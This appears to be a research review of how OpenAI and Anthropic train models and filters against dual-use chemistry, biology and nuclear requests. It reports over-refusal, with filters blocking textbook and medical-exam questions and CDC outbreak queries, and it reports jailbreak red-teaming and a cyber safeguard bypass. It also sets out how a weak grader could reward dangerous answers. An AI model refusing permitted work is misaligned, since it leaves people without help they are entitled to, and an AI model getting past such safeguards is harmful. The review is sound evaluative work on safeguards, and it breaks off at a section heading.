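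GPT-5, the first model OpenAI trained this way, declined to give figures for the fireworks request. It pointed to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to write a checklist for the supplier or a circuit template without numbers. This is safer than o3's answer and more useful than o3's refusal, but a licensed professional who wanted the figures still didn't get them. Safe completion reduces the harm of a mistaken refusal but doesn't remove it, particularly for specialists, who often need the detail that the policy withholds.

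### Results

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one to refuse and the other to use safe completion, and kept everything else the same. They also compared two products, o3 and GPT-5 with reasoning, which differ in many other ways.

The main test used about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on sensitive subjects, with four answers to each. In the controlled comparison, safe completion improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on harmless and malicious ones. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Part of that gain may be because GPT-5 is a more capable model.

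In the controlled comparison, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. The scale inflates this gain somewhat, because a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2. The gains on harmless and dual-use prompts, where users have more legitimate need for an answer, were small.

Human reviewers also compared pairs of answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all on illicit behaviour, without knowing which model wrote each answer.

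| Measure | Refusal-trained version | Safe-completion version | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe (%) | 87 | 90 | 85 | 90 |
| Judged the more helpful of the pair (%) | 30 | 53 | 32 | 56 |
| Average safety rating (0 to 3) | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |

Helpfulness improved substantially and safety improved slightly, and the mistakes also became milder. The share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled comparison and by half between o3 and GPT-5.

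For biology, Yuan and colleagues used a separate set of 620 prompts. A fully detailed answer to most of them could help someone cause harm, while some only looked dangerous. In the controlled comparison, the two versions were equally safe, and the safe-completion version was about half a point more helpful on the four-point scale. GPT-5 did substantially better than o3 on both safety and helpfulness. An automated grader rated the potential harm of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderate or high 14.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.7 per cent for o3's.

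The only clean comparison shows that, with safe completion, a model can become more helpful on biological questions without becoming less safe. That is a considerable achievement, but it mostly addresses over-refusal. It doesn't show that safe completion makes models safer in biology, although these results are often described that way. GPT-5 refused about the same share of BioTIER's risky prompts as the older o4-mini, which fits this reading, though those results include the effect of any filters.

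### Who can judge a specialist's answer

The strongest objection to safe completion is that scoring an answer about virology may take as much specialist knowledge as writing the question. A grader that misses the dangerous part of an answer will rate the answer fully safe.

Under this formula, such a mistake can train the model to give dangerous answers. Suppose the grader detects the danger in a complete protocol with probability $q$, giving $s = 0$ when it does and $s = 1$ when it doesn't. With the invented scores above, the protocol earns $1 - q$ on average and the general explanation earns 0.6, so the protocol scores higher whenever $q$ is below 0.4. On a theme where the grader detects almost nothing, training would push the model towards full answers, whereas a missing example in refusal training only leaves the model's behaviour to depend on how it happens to generalise.

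One reply to the objection is that, by the same calculation, the grader doesn't have to be perfect. If it catches the protocol 84 per cent of the time, as OpenAI's filter did on the hard cases, the protocol earns only 0.16, far less than the general explanation. But 84 per cent is an average, and the rate could be close to zero on some themes.

A second reply is that the grader may not need to be able to judge whether the details are correct. OpenAI's rule for dual-use biology forbids detailed, actionable help, and a grader can detect quantities and numbered steps without being able to tell whether they would work. But the grader is then relying on surface features, and a short, general remark that identifies the right approach could be more dangerous than a long protocol that everyone in the field knows.

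The grader may also know more than the objection implies. In OpenAI's tests for ChatGPT agent, every model beat the 80th-percentile score of biologists with doctorates on multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge. But on open-ended questions about repairing a faulty protocol, none reached the 42 per cent median of 19 doctoral scientists. Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts who tried the agent also found errors that could waste months of a moderately experienced user's work. OpenAI tested models built to answer questions, not the grader that scores safety, and a model can know the science without knowing which parts of it are dangerous.

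Yuan and colleagues' check with human reviewers doesn't settle the matter, because they chose the reviewers for a good record on knowledge work, not for expertise in the subjects. The reviewers also did not see OpenAI's policy, and the researchers present the ratings as reflecting public views of safety. For the 620 biology prompts, the paper reports only automated grading. Biologists had labelled the test cases for the agent's filter a month earlier, so OpenAI could presumably have asked some of them to grade a sample of these answers.

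GPT-5 and o3 did equally badly on BioTIER's secret theme CA-1, which suggests that the problem is real. The change of training method made no visible difference there. The grader may not have recognised the theme as dangerous, or the policy may allow such answers.

Safe completion still needs realistic requests. The model can only practise on requests that someone supplies, and Yuan and colleagues don't say who wrote the training requests. Real ChatGPT conversations, which they used for testing, are one possible source, since working scientists use ChatGPT. Anthropic has its models generate specialist-style requests for its filters.

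### Independent tests and the 2026 models

OpenAI used safe completion in all its GPT-5 models. The most informative outside test is *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which has 115 sets of requests. Each set contains a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, plus four rewordings of the ambiguous one. The test covered 20 models, including GPT-5.4, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade the answers.

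GPT-5.4 had the best combined score for safety and helpfulness, at 0.56 out of 1. A perfect score is unrealistic because a model can't be very helpful with malicious requests. GPT-5.4 was also more consistent within a set than Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, but the two models' average safety was about the same.

Across all the models, general answers to ambiguous requests were less safe than the theory of safe completion suggests. The grader judged 58 per cent of them unsafe, compared with 52 per cent of direct, unrestricted answers. Models may give general answers more often to riskier requests, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but leaving out the steps clearly wasn't enough to make an answer safe. When models turned the request into a safer task and answered that concretely, the grader judged 19 per cent of the answers unsafe. OpenAI's training rewards both approaches,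 but these results favour answering a safer task over giving a general answer.

Rewording a request also affected whether the answer was safe. Only 53 per cent of the ambiguous requests got a safe answer in all five wordings, and 25 per cent got a mixture of safe and unsafe answers. Yuan and colleagues had criticised refusal training for this kind of brittleness, and OpenAI's newer models still show it. GPT-5.4's scores varied much more when Uppaal and colleagues counted all its answers than when they counted only the safe ones, so a change of wording often switched it between safe and unsafe answers.

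They also showed each model the ambiguous requests it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 often chose a restricted answer or a refusal. It could identify the risk when asked about it directly but had failed to act on it while answering, so more examples of dangerous requests would not obviously fix the problem.

The models were least consistent on hazardous substances and privacy. They also did worse on requests for explanation and troubleshooting than on requests for planning, where it is obvious that the user wants steps. This is a problem in the sciences, because a practitioner is more likely to ask why something failed than for a plan.

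The grading in this study supports the objection about expertise. Four computer science undergraduates scored 120 answers to check the automated grader. The grader rated harm about 0.7 points lower than they did on ambiguous requests, on a scale from 0 to 3, but almost agreed with them on harmless and malicious ones. If OpenAI's graders make similar errors, they make them on the dual-use requests the company designed the method to handle. The undergraduates were not specialists in hazardous substances, and Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that specialised fields may need expert-designed prompts and separate safety criteria.

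Another independent test, *DUAL-Bench* (2025), covers models that handle images as well as text. The GPT-5 family had the highest average rate of safe completion, at only 7.9 per cent. The larger models still mostly either refused or complied.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. The test requests came from real use and from human red-teamers. OpenAI says the gains extend to severe cases where the danger lies in the context rather than in an explicit request, as in the fireworks question that o3 failed. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and there is no published breakdown by specialist field to compare them with.

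Most researchers may not notice such improvements if most refusals come from filters rather than the model, as they did for GPT-5.5 in BioSecBench-Refusal.

In cyber security, OpenAI still relies on trained refusals, which it says it combines with classifiers and later detection of abuse. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read signals inside the model. Partial answers are less useful in this field. Some users can make do with a general description of a flaw, but a defender who has to show that the flaw is real needs working code, and so does an attacker.

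## Anthropic: filters trained on generated specialist requests

Safe completion still depends on realistic requests, which are expensive and risky to collect from specialists. For Anthropic's filters, people write down what is allowed and forbidden, and a language model then writes the examples. If those examples are realistic, a developer could fill the gaps in its training data without hiring many specialists.

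### From written rules to examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which is named after its list of rules, called a constitution. The published example of a constitution is for a filter against chemical weapons. It forbids help with obtaining, making or delivering the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention, an international treaty, controls most strictly, or with getting round the controls on buying them. It permits everyday chemistry, such as cooking and cleaning products. It also permits harmful subjects unrelated to chemistry, such as fraud, because other safeguards deal with those.

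The training examples come from these rules in five steps:

1. A model trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, writes requests for each category in the rules.
2. The same model writes both harmful and harmless answers to the requests.
3. Another model removes any refusals that have slipped in.
4. Models vary the examples by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known ways of disguising a request.
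5. Developers add a pool of harmless requests and answers from outside contractors, to limit over-refusal. They don't use real users' conversations for this.

When a new danger appears, the developers can change the rules and generate new examples, without asking people to collect any.

Anthropic trained two filters on this material. The input filter judges the user's request. The output filter judges the answer while the model is still writing it, and after each token it estimates

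$$p_t = \Pr(\text{the whole answer will be harmful} \mid \text{its first } t \text{ tokens})$$

The system stops the answer as soon as $p_t$ passes a threshold. In a check of about 10,000 attempted attacks, harmful information appeared before the cut-off in 1.17 per cent.

The filters worked best when Anthropic built them from a model without refusal training. Sharma and colleagues suspect that refusal training leaves biases in a model, such as treating every discussion of explosives as harmful when the rules make finer distinctions. They didn't test this directly, but it matches the account of surface cues in the invented example, and it comes from a developer that can see its own training data.

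### The first filters in tests

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to make it answer ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to 15,000 dollars for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

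The improved version covered only chemical weapons, ran on a smaller model and had a much longer list of permitted subjects. In automated tests, the model blocked 95 per cent of attempts with the filters and 14 per cent without them. The filters increased refusals of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7 per cent. The refusal figure is approximate because it represents only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

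Both tests used ten questions fixed in advance. Anthropic chose the red-teamers for their available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgement, and they had to find new ways of asking the same questions. A high score therefore shows that the filters are hard to get past by rewording a question, but it is much weaker evidence that they cover the range of questions a chemist or virologist would think of.

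### Blocked chemistry questions

The figure for ordinary conversations hides a large difference between lay and advanced chemistry.

| Harmless questions | Blocked by the filters (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Claude conversations | 0.38 |
| Chemistry questions from chatbot users | 3.4 |
| MMLU chemistry (broad knowledge test) | 1.5 |
| GPQA chemistry (graduate-level test) | 26.05 |

The first two figures are refusals in addition to the model's own. The filters blocked graduate-level questions about 17 times as often as questions in the broader test.

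Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the filter's limited understanding of difficult chemistry, and they have some evidence. Larger filters with the same resistance to attacks generally blocked fewer harmless questions of both kinds. A better model would presumably reduce this problem whatever the training data contained.

But the examples probably matter too. Most of the permitted chemistry in the published rules is at school or household level, such as high-school laboratory procedures, food preservation and the chemistry of soap. Almost none of it resembles the daily problems of a research chemist. Advanced technical vocabulary would therefore appear mostly in the forbidden examples, and a filter trained on these rules could learn to treat that vocabulary as a sign of harm.

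The developers also avoided the cases that might have taught the difference. For the prototype, they used a model to invent new attacks, along with harmless examples for comparison. They left this material out of the improved version because the supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories and made the data noisy. They advise others to check that such examples do not approach the boundary. That's sensible if no one is available to label them reliably, but under the missing-examples explanation, a filter most needs the questions near the boundary, and a specialist could have labelled many of them.

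Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible while keeping mistaken blocks below set limits on OR-Bench and on WildChat, a large collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Both datasets cover mainly everyday topics, so a filter could block a quarter of graduate-level chemistry requests and still stay within the limits.

In one experiment, adding harmless examples generated from the permitted rules to the contractors' pool improved the filters' ability to catch attacks by more than 40 per cent. Harmless examples help more than the missing-examples explanation predicts because a filter blocks requests that score above a threshold. If harmless questions get lower scores, the developer can lower the threshold without blocking more of them, and so catch more attacks. Better harmless examples can therefore reduce both missed attacks and wrongly blocked harmless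 questions.

### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two filters with one that judges each answer together with the request. This was safer but needed 50 per cent more computing, so they split the work into two stages. In the final system, the first stage is a probe, a very simple classifier that uses signals the model computes anyway. It passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a stronger filter, and the system combines the two scores, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. When the probe wrongly flags an exchange, this usually just adds some computing, because the stronger filter also scores the exchange before anything is refused.

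| System | Computing cost of filters (first system = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038 |
| Two stages | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050 |

The final system's filters cost about a fortieth as much to run as the single filter, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they add roughly 1 per cent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Red-teamers made an estimated 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious breach and no universal jailbreak. A serious breach is an attack that answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. If the system had been as easy to breach as the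 first one in the table, that many attempts would have produced about four serious breaches on average, so finding one is encouraging but could partly be luck.

Anthropic also describes the refusal rate of 0.05 per cent as an 87 per cent drop from the original system. The baseline is the 0.38 per cent reported in the 2025 paper, which was measured on a different model, in a different month and under different rules. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the older design refused 0.073 per cent, so the drop was about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The final system's reduction in computing is a clearer improvement than its lower refusal rate.

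A rate of 0.05 per cent also says little about specialists. Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 conversations were about advanced biology, and that the filter blocked a quarter of them and nothing else. The overall rate would be

$$0.002 \times 0.25 = 0.0005 = 0.05\%$$

The share of advanced conversations is invented, but the calculation shows that refusals can be frequent in one profession even when the average rate is very low. This is a concern here because Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did, though they give no figure. For future work, they suggest training data closer to real traffic and generated examples aimed at the boundary, both of which the first version lacked.

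### The protections for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first used the method in a major release in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. The company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction, so it applied stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the rules sorted uses into three categories: prohibited, possibly permissible but relevant to the threat, and clearly permissible. A model generated requests and answers for all three. At first, the filters covered only biological weapons.

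The middle category matters most for dual-use research, and Anthropic doesn't say which parts of it the filters should block. Instead, it exempted vetted organisations from some of the filters. For Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it deliberately used a broad biology filter.

Anthropic intended the protections to stop sustained help over weeks or months. It acknowledges that they also often withhold single textbook-level facts that anyone can look up, which it did not intend. These refusals could still result from how strict Anthropic chose to make the filter, since a developer may accept such mistakes, but Anthropic did not decide that these particular facts were dangerous.

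Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives test results for filters that were candidates for release.

| Test | Blocked (%) |
|---|---|
| WMDP (questions standing in for hazardous knowledge) | 64.6 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 72.3 |
| Material from Anthropic's own trial of planning a biological attack | 100 |
| 25 questions by a biology expert, in 10,000 disguised versions | 99.7 |

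Anthropic uses the first two rows to check coverage, so a higher number is better. But it says it didn't expect to block everything in these tests, because the test writers left out the most dangerous questions. Some of the blocked questions must therefore be ones a virologist could reasonably ask. Someone worried about attackers would see the 72.3 per cent as evidence of good coverage, while someone who works with viruses would see it as evidence of over-refusal.

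The 99.7 per cent in the last row is the best direct evidence that filters trained on generated requests can recognise danger in a question that a specialist wrote. But all 10,000 versions come from 25 questions, which the expert wrote to represent what an attacker would be expected to ask. Most such questions would presumably fall under headings already in the rules.

Anthropic also tested how quickly it could repair a filter. It took about 16,000 prompts from the earlier red-teaming, had a model generate variations on the attacks in the first half, and trained a filter on the result. The success rate of attacks in the second half fell from 11 to 0.53 per cent, and building the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes. However, the share of harmless graduate-level biology questions that the filter blocked rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent.

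This is the closest Anthropic's published work comes to a controlled test of the missing-examples explanation, and the result fits. The new data added only dangerous examples, and the filter got better at catching attacks but worse on harmless questions. Anthropic believes it can offset the decline on harmless questions by generating more advanced but harmless biology examples, but it does not report trying this.

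### A filter for secrets

The problem is harder for nuclear weapons, because the people who know which questions are dangerous may not be allowed to say why. Staff of the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list so that it could share it with a private company without revealing the underlying knowledge.

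Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test it, the company used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of others, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that Anthropic generated more than 300, and did so to protect its users' privacy. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled the prompts correctly, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

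The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct overall. It follows that about 73 per cent of the prompts were worrying and only around 80 were harmless. With no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts, the true false alarm rate could still be up to about 4 per cent. That would matter in use, where nearly all conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. If 1 in 100 were worrying, a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce about as many false alarms as correct ones.

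According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), Anthropic used the generated prompts to both train and test the classifier. If so, the test mostly shows that the classifier learned to recognize the kind of prompts the generator produces. The NNSA's check could catch wrong labels, but not types of question missing from the generated prompts.

Results on real traffic were more mixed. Anthropic ran the classifier as an experiment on part of Claude's traffic, and it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, which had put nuclear weapons in the news. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, recognised them as harmless. Anthropic concludes that real conversations often fall into grey areas that are hard to capture with generated data. The classifier also flagged deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic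 red-teamers who did not know it was running. Their prompts are a fairer test than the 300 prompts, though openly worrying requests are the easiest to catch.

### Where specialists came in

Specialists took part in all three projects, but they didn't write the bulk of the examples in any of them.

| Part of the work | Chemical weapons filter | Claude Opus 4's biology filter | Nuclear classifier |
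|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Three of the paper's authors, credited with expertise in the hazards | Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere advised on the threat | Indicators from the NNSA |
| Training examples | Models | Models | Models, according to Axios |
| Test questions | Ten fixed questions | 25 by a biology expert, and public tests | Models, from NNSA examples |
| Grading | Models | Models | The NNSA |

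Two of the projects relied less on specialists for grading than for any other step. To decide whether an attack had worked, Sharma and colleagues had a model without safeguards answer each question, and had a model list the key points in those answers. Another model then counted how many of those points appeared in the answer the attacker obtained. Specialists could not have graded thousands of long answers as quickly. But the developers found that the method did not reliably distinguish general knowledge from information that someone could act on, and that many answers with fairly high scores were much less useful than an unprotected model's. Ganguli and colleagues had the same problem with crowdworkers in 2022.

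Specialists can help at this point by checking labels, as the NNSA did. Checking a few hundred labels takes far less time than writing thousands of requests, and doesn't require the specialist to disclose anything secret. Anthropic could presumably ask biologists to check the labels on its boundary cases, although, as in CyberDualEval, they would not always agree.

### Whether generated requests resemble real ones

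No published study seems to have compared generated requests with ones that specialists wrote, so the evidence is indirect. It also differs between dangerous and harmless requests.

The evidence on dangerous requests is fairly favourable. Claude Opus 4, which had the filter, refused far more of BioTIER's risky prompts than Claude Sonnet 4, which didn't. Other differences between the models may have contributed. SecureBio, which built the test, had also advised Anthropic on the threat, so the test and the filter may be based on the same view of what is dangerous. Still, a filter that had only learned to recognise crude requests would not have produced such a gap.

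The kind of attacker Anthropic had in mind also makes realistic requests easier to generate. Anthropic built the protections against people with basic scientific training who need help at every stage. Their requests would read like those of a student with harmful intentions, and a model can probably imitate a student better than an experienced virologist. A specialist might ask for only one missing detail, and Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker against threats that need little guidance.

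A generator has to start from a category on the list, however. If nobody lists a subject, the model writes no requests about it, and generating or translating more examples will not help. This may be one reason the strictest Claude models still answered many of the prompts in BioTIER's secret theme. The method needs specialists for the rules rather than the examples, which a few people can manage, but one omission from the rules affects all the data generated from them.

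The results on harmless requests are much worse. The filters blocked between 18 and 26 per cent of graduate-level chemistry and biology questions, and in BioSecBench-Refusal, filters blocked much routine research. Writing such requests convincingly is also hard for a model, because it has to know what a practitioner would ask in the middle of a project. OpenAI's models fell short of doctoral scientists on practical problems of that kind.

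Harmless expert-level requests are also the easiest for a developer to get from real people, because they are safe to collect and working scientists type them into Claude every day. Anthropic kept users' conversations out of the first filters' harmless pool, and in May 2025 it planned to improve the filters with feedback from customers. A cheaper first step would be to mix a few hundred generated requests with ones that biologists had written about their own work, and ask other biologists to tell them apart.

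## Claude Fable 5: a deliberately broad biology filter in public use

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all of biology, and ordinary users began to get refusals that had mostly affected specialists. Anthropic had said from the start that it made the filter too broad on purpose, so the model's refusal to answer questions from school textbooks is weaker evidence for the missing-examples explanation than it seems.

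### Launch, suspension and return

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra filters, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of vetted organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this class.

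The filters covered cyber security, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a filter flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported from early data that more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no fallback. Like the refusal rates of its earlier filters, that average covers every subject, so it gives little information about biology.

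Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models because Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company trained a new cyber filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests in routine coding. Anthropic's quick repair of a biology filter in 2025 had the same side effect. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported their return on 1 July.

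Users immediately complained about the biology filter. NDTV Profit (2026) collected posts from users who had set it off with questions about mitochondria, unsolved problems in cancer research and how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. The notice they saw described the safeguards as "intentionally broad right now" and warned that they might flag safe, routine work. Some users thought Anthropic had weakened the model in exchange for its return. But Anthropic's account of the changes mentions only the cyber filter, and the company had said at launch that most biology and chemistry requests would fall back.

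AIChief's *Claude Fable dodges the powerhouse of the cell* describes tests that The Verge, a technology news site, ran itself. Fable 5 would not explain what causes hay fever, how asthma medicine works, how antibiotic resistance develops or how Ebola spreads, but it answered "what is cancer" and "what is DNA". When Fable 5 declined, Opus 4.8 usually gave an accurate answer, and the user who asked about mitochondria also got a basic reply along with the notice. The block therefore caused little inconvenience for casual questions. The pattern is still odd, because a question about hay fever is no more dangerous than one about DNA.

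### Fable 5 on medical questions

The best evidence on what the filter blocked comes from Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. They gave Fable 5 eight sets of medical questions, asked each question once, and counted refusals separately from wrong answers. They gave the same questions to Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5. The tests took place before Anthropic narrowed the filter in August.

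| Question set | Content | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Diagnosing rare diseases from lists of symptoms | 1,122 | 99.4 |
| PathVQA | Images of diseased tissue | 171 | 41.5 |
| PubMedQA | Questions about the findings of published studies | 1,000 | 20.0 |
| MedQA | US medical licensing exam | 1,273 | 17.4 |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist board exams | 2,450 | 12.4 |
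| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist questions with clinical images | 400 | 8.0 |
| VQA-RAD and SLAKE | Radiology images | 429 | 0 |

The zero in the last row follows from the totals, since the six other sets account for all 1,945 refusals. The three comparison models refused at most 0.4 per cent of the questions in any exam or literature set, and none of the rare-disease cases.

Fable 5's refusals depended little on a question's difficulty and much more on its subject. Of the 258 licensing exam questions that it refused or answered wrongly, all three other models answered 215 correctly. The exam's first part, Step 1, tests the basic science that students learn before they treat patients, and 92 per cent of the refusals fell there. The counts imply that Fable 5 refused about 30 per cent of the Step 1 questions and 3 per cent of the rest. On the specialist questions with images, it refused roughly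 29 per cent in basic science and 4 per cent elsewhere.

A filter meant to catch research biology might well also catch first-year medical physiology and pharmacology, because they share so much vocabulary. Questions about managing patients are worded differently, and most of them got through.

The rare-disease cases are harder to explain. Each prompt listed a patient's symptoms and asked for the ten most likely diagnoses, and Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122. Okonkwo and colleagues then sent the refused cases again with a plainer prompt, and Fable 5 answered 104 of them. They also report a refusal rate of 99.7 per cent in a group made up mostly of severe inherited metabolic disorders in children, and 48.8 per cent in a smaller group whose answered cases were nearly all autoimmune diseases of adults.

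The paper presents these rates as results of the original prompt, but they must come from the second, plainer one. The groups add up to 1,115 cases, and the rates imply 1,011 refusals, exactly the number left after the plainer prompt. With the original prompt, Fable 5 refused almost everything, whatever the type of disease. With the plainer one, it answered 42 of the 82 cases in the smaller group, but only 2 of the 624 in the metabolic group.

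This makes the wording more important than Okonkwo and colleagues suggest, at least for some diseases. They describe the change as removing the clinical role, in which the model was assisting a specialist physician. But the second prompt also replaced "phenotype features", a term from genetics, with "clinical features". Either change could have made the request look less like research. Some of the 104 answers may also be due to chance, because nobody sent the original prompt a second time as a control. Fable 5 answered two of three cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue, and refused the third.

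The new wording made little difference for the metabolic cases. Their symptom lists probably contain more biochemistry than those of other diseases, which would fit a filter that reacts to technical vocabulary, but the study didn't test individual terms.

### Which safeguard was responsible

Okonkwo and colleagues say they can't tell from outside which safeguard caused the refusals. They say it could have been Anthropic's biology filter, blocking material far outside its stated purpose, or another safeguard that Anthropic had not described.

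The biology filter is by far the more likely of the two. The study treats the filter as meant to catch dual-use research that could help an attacker, but Anthropic's launch post also said that most biology and chemistry requests would fall back for now. Refusals of basic medical science easily fit that description. Given that, it is surprising how many of the exam questions got an answer.

The researchers' second reason for doubt was that no older model took over. The interface listed Fable 5 as the model in all 1,945 refusals. *Behold Mythos!*, a summary of the release from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Fable 5 can be set either to refuse flagged requests or to pass them to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the same publisher, says that the switch to Opus 4.8 was automatic in Anthropic's own apps. The researchers sent their questions through the programming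 interface, so one would expect outright refusals.

The form of the refusals also points to a filter. Of the 305 refusals on the specialist board exams, 266 had no text. The other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning before the block, as would happen if a filter checked the answer as the model wrote it. A model that had learned to decline would normally have written a refusal.

### The hantavirus outbreak

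Some reported refusals could be mistaken for Fable 5's but probably came from an earlier model. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during an outbreak of hantavirus, a dangerous infection that people usually catch from rodents. Its summary of the episode doesn't name the model.

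The dates make Fable 5 unlikely. On 11 May, Bloomberg Law's *CDC Takes Back Seat as Hantavirus Tests US Health Response* (2026) described a week of headlines about the outbreak on the cruise ship Hondius. The CDC (2026) announced the end of its response on 24 June. Between those dates, the public could use Fable 5 only from 9 to 12 June. An Opus model is a better guess. In *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, pell reports a similar case with Opus 4.7. When pell asked how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine, the filter paused the chat and offered to continue it with the older Sonnet 4.

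If the CDC's researchers were also using an Opus model, their experience is better evidence of missing examples than Fable 5's refusals are. Anthropic describes its earlier biology filters as covering a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. A filter with that aim has to distinguish an outbreak response from an attack, and Anthropic had not said the whole subject was off limits. However, nobody has published what the researchers asked, and vaccine work can involve growing a live virus, which is also among the subjects where OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT agent said the model should withhold detail.

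Constantin's article also reports that researchers at Cisco got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. Claude evidently refused requests from public-health staff in the same year that it gave this information to determined testers, though possibly in different versions.

### Why Anthropic chose to block so much

At the launch, Anthropic said its narrow biology filter might no longer be enough because it was worried about well-resourced attackers and the new model could do more real scientific work. In one test on the harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into cells, models of this class outperformed specialised protein software without any training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

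Anthropic also wanted to release the model quickly. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the alternative to a very broad filter was to delay the release for weeks or months while Anthropic improved the safeguards.

A little arithmetic shows why this reasoning leads to blocked textbook questions. Let $p$ be the probability, as far as the filter can tell, that a request is dangerous. Let $M$ be the harm from answering a dangerous request and $B$ the harm from blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when

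$$p\,M > (1-p)\,B, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{B}{B+M}$$

If $M$ is a million times $B$, the filter should block any request with an estimated probability of being dangerous above about one in a million. A person can be that sure that a question about caterpillars is harmless, but a small, fast classifier may not be, and would then block it. The fallback to Opus 4.8 also leads to more blocking, because a user who still gets an answer loses less, which makes $B$ smaller and lowers the threshold.

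Anthropic's choices for other models fit this account. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that biology and chemistry questions don't trigger a fallback in Claude Opus 5, released in July, because Anthropic considers that model less dangerous in those fields. The difference in breadth was in line with the company's estimate of $M$.

Outsiders can't easily check that estimate. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of the chemical and biological risk assessment for the later Mythos 5.1, points out that Anthropic let outside groups review other risks but disclosed no independent assessment of this one.

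Some public evidence suggests that attackers disguise their requests, which is the problem a broad filter is meant to solve. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips reports on five cases in which users got round regional restrictions and hid the purpose of their biological research. Anthropic says only that the work could have supported weapons development.

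A filter that blocks a whole subject, such as biology, can catch disguised requests unlike any in its training data, because it only has to recognise the subject. Breadth can therefore make up for missing specialist examples, including examples of dangers that nobody has thought to list, but the filter also blocks users with harmless requests.

### The August update

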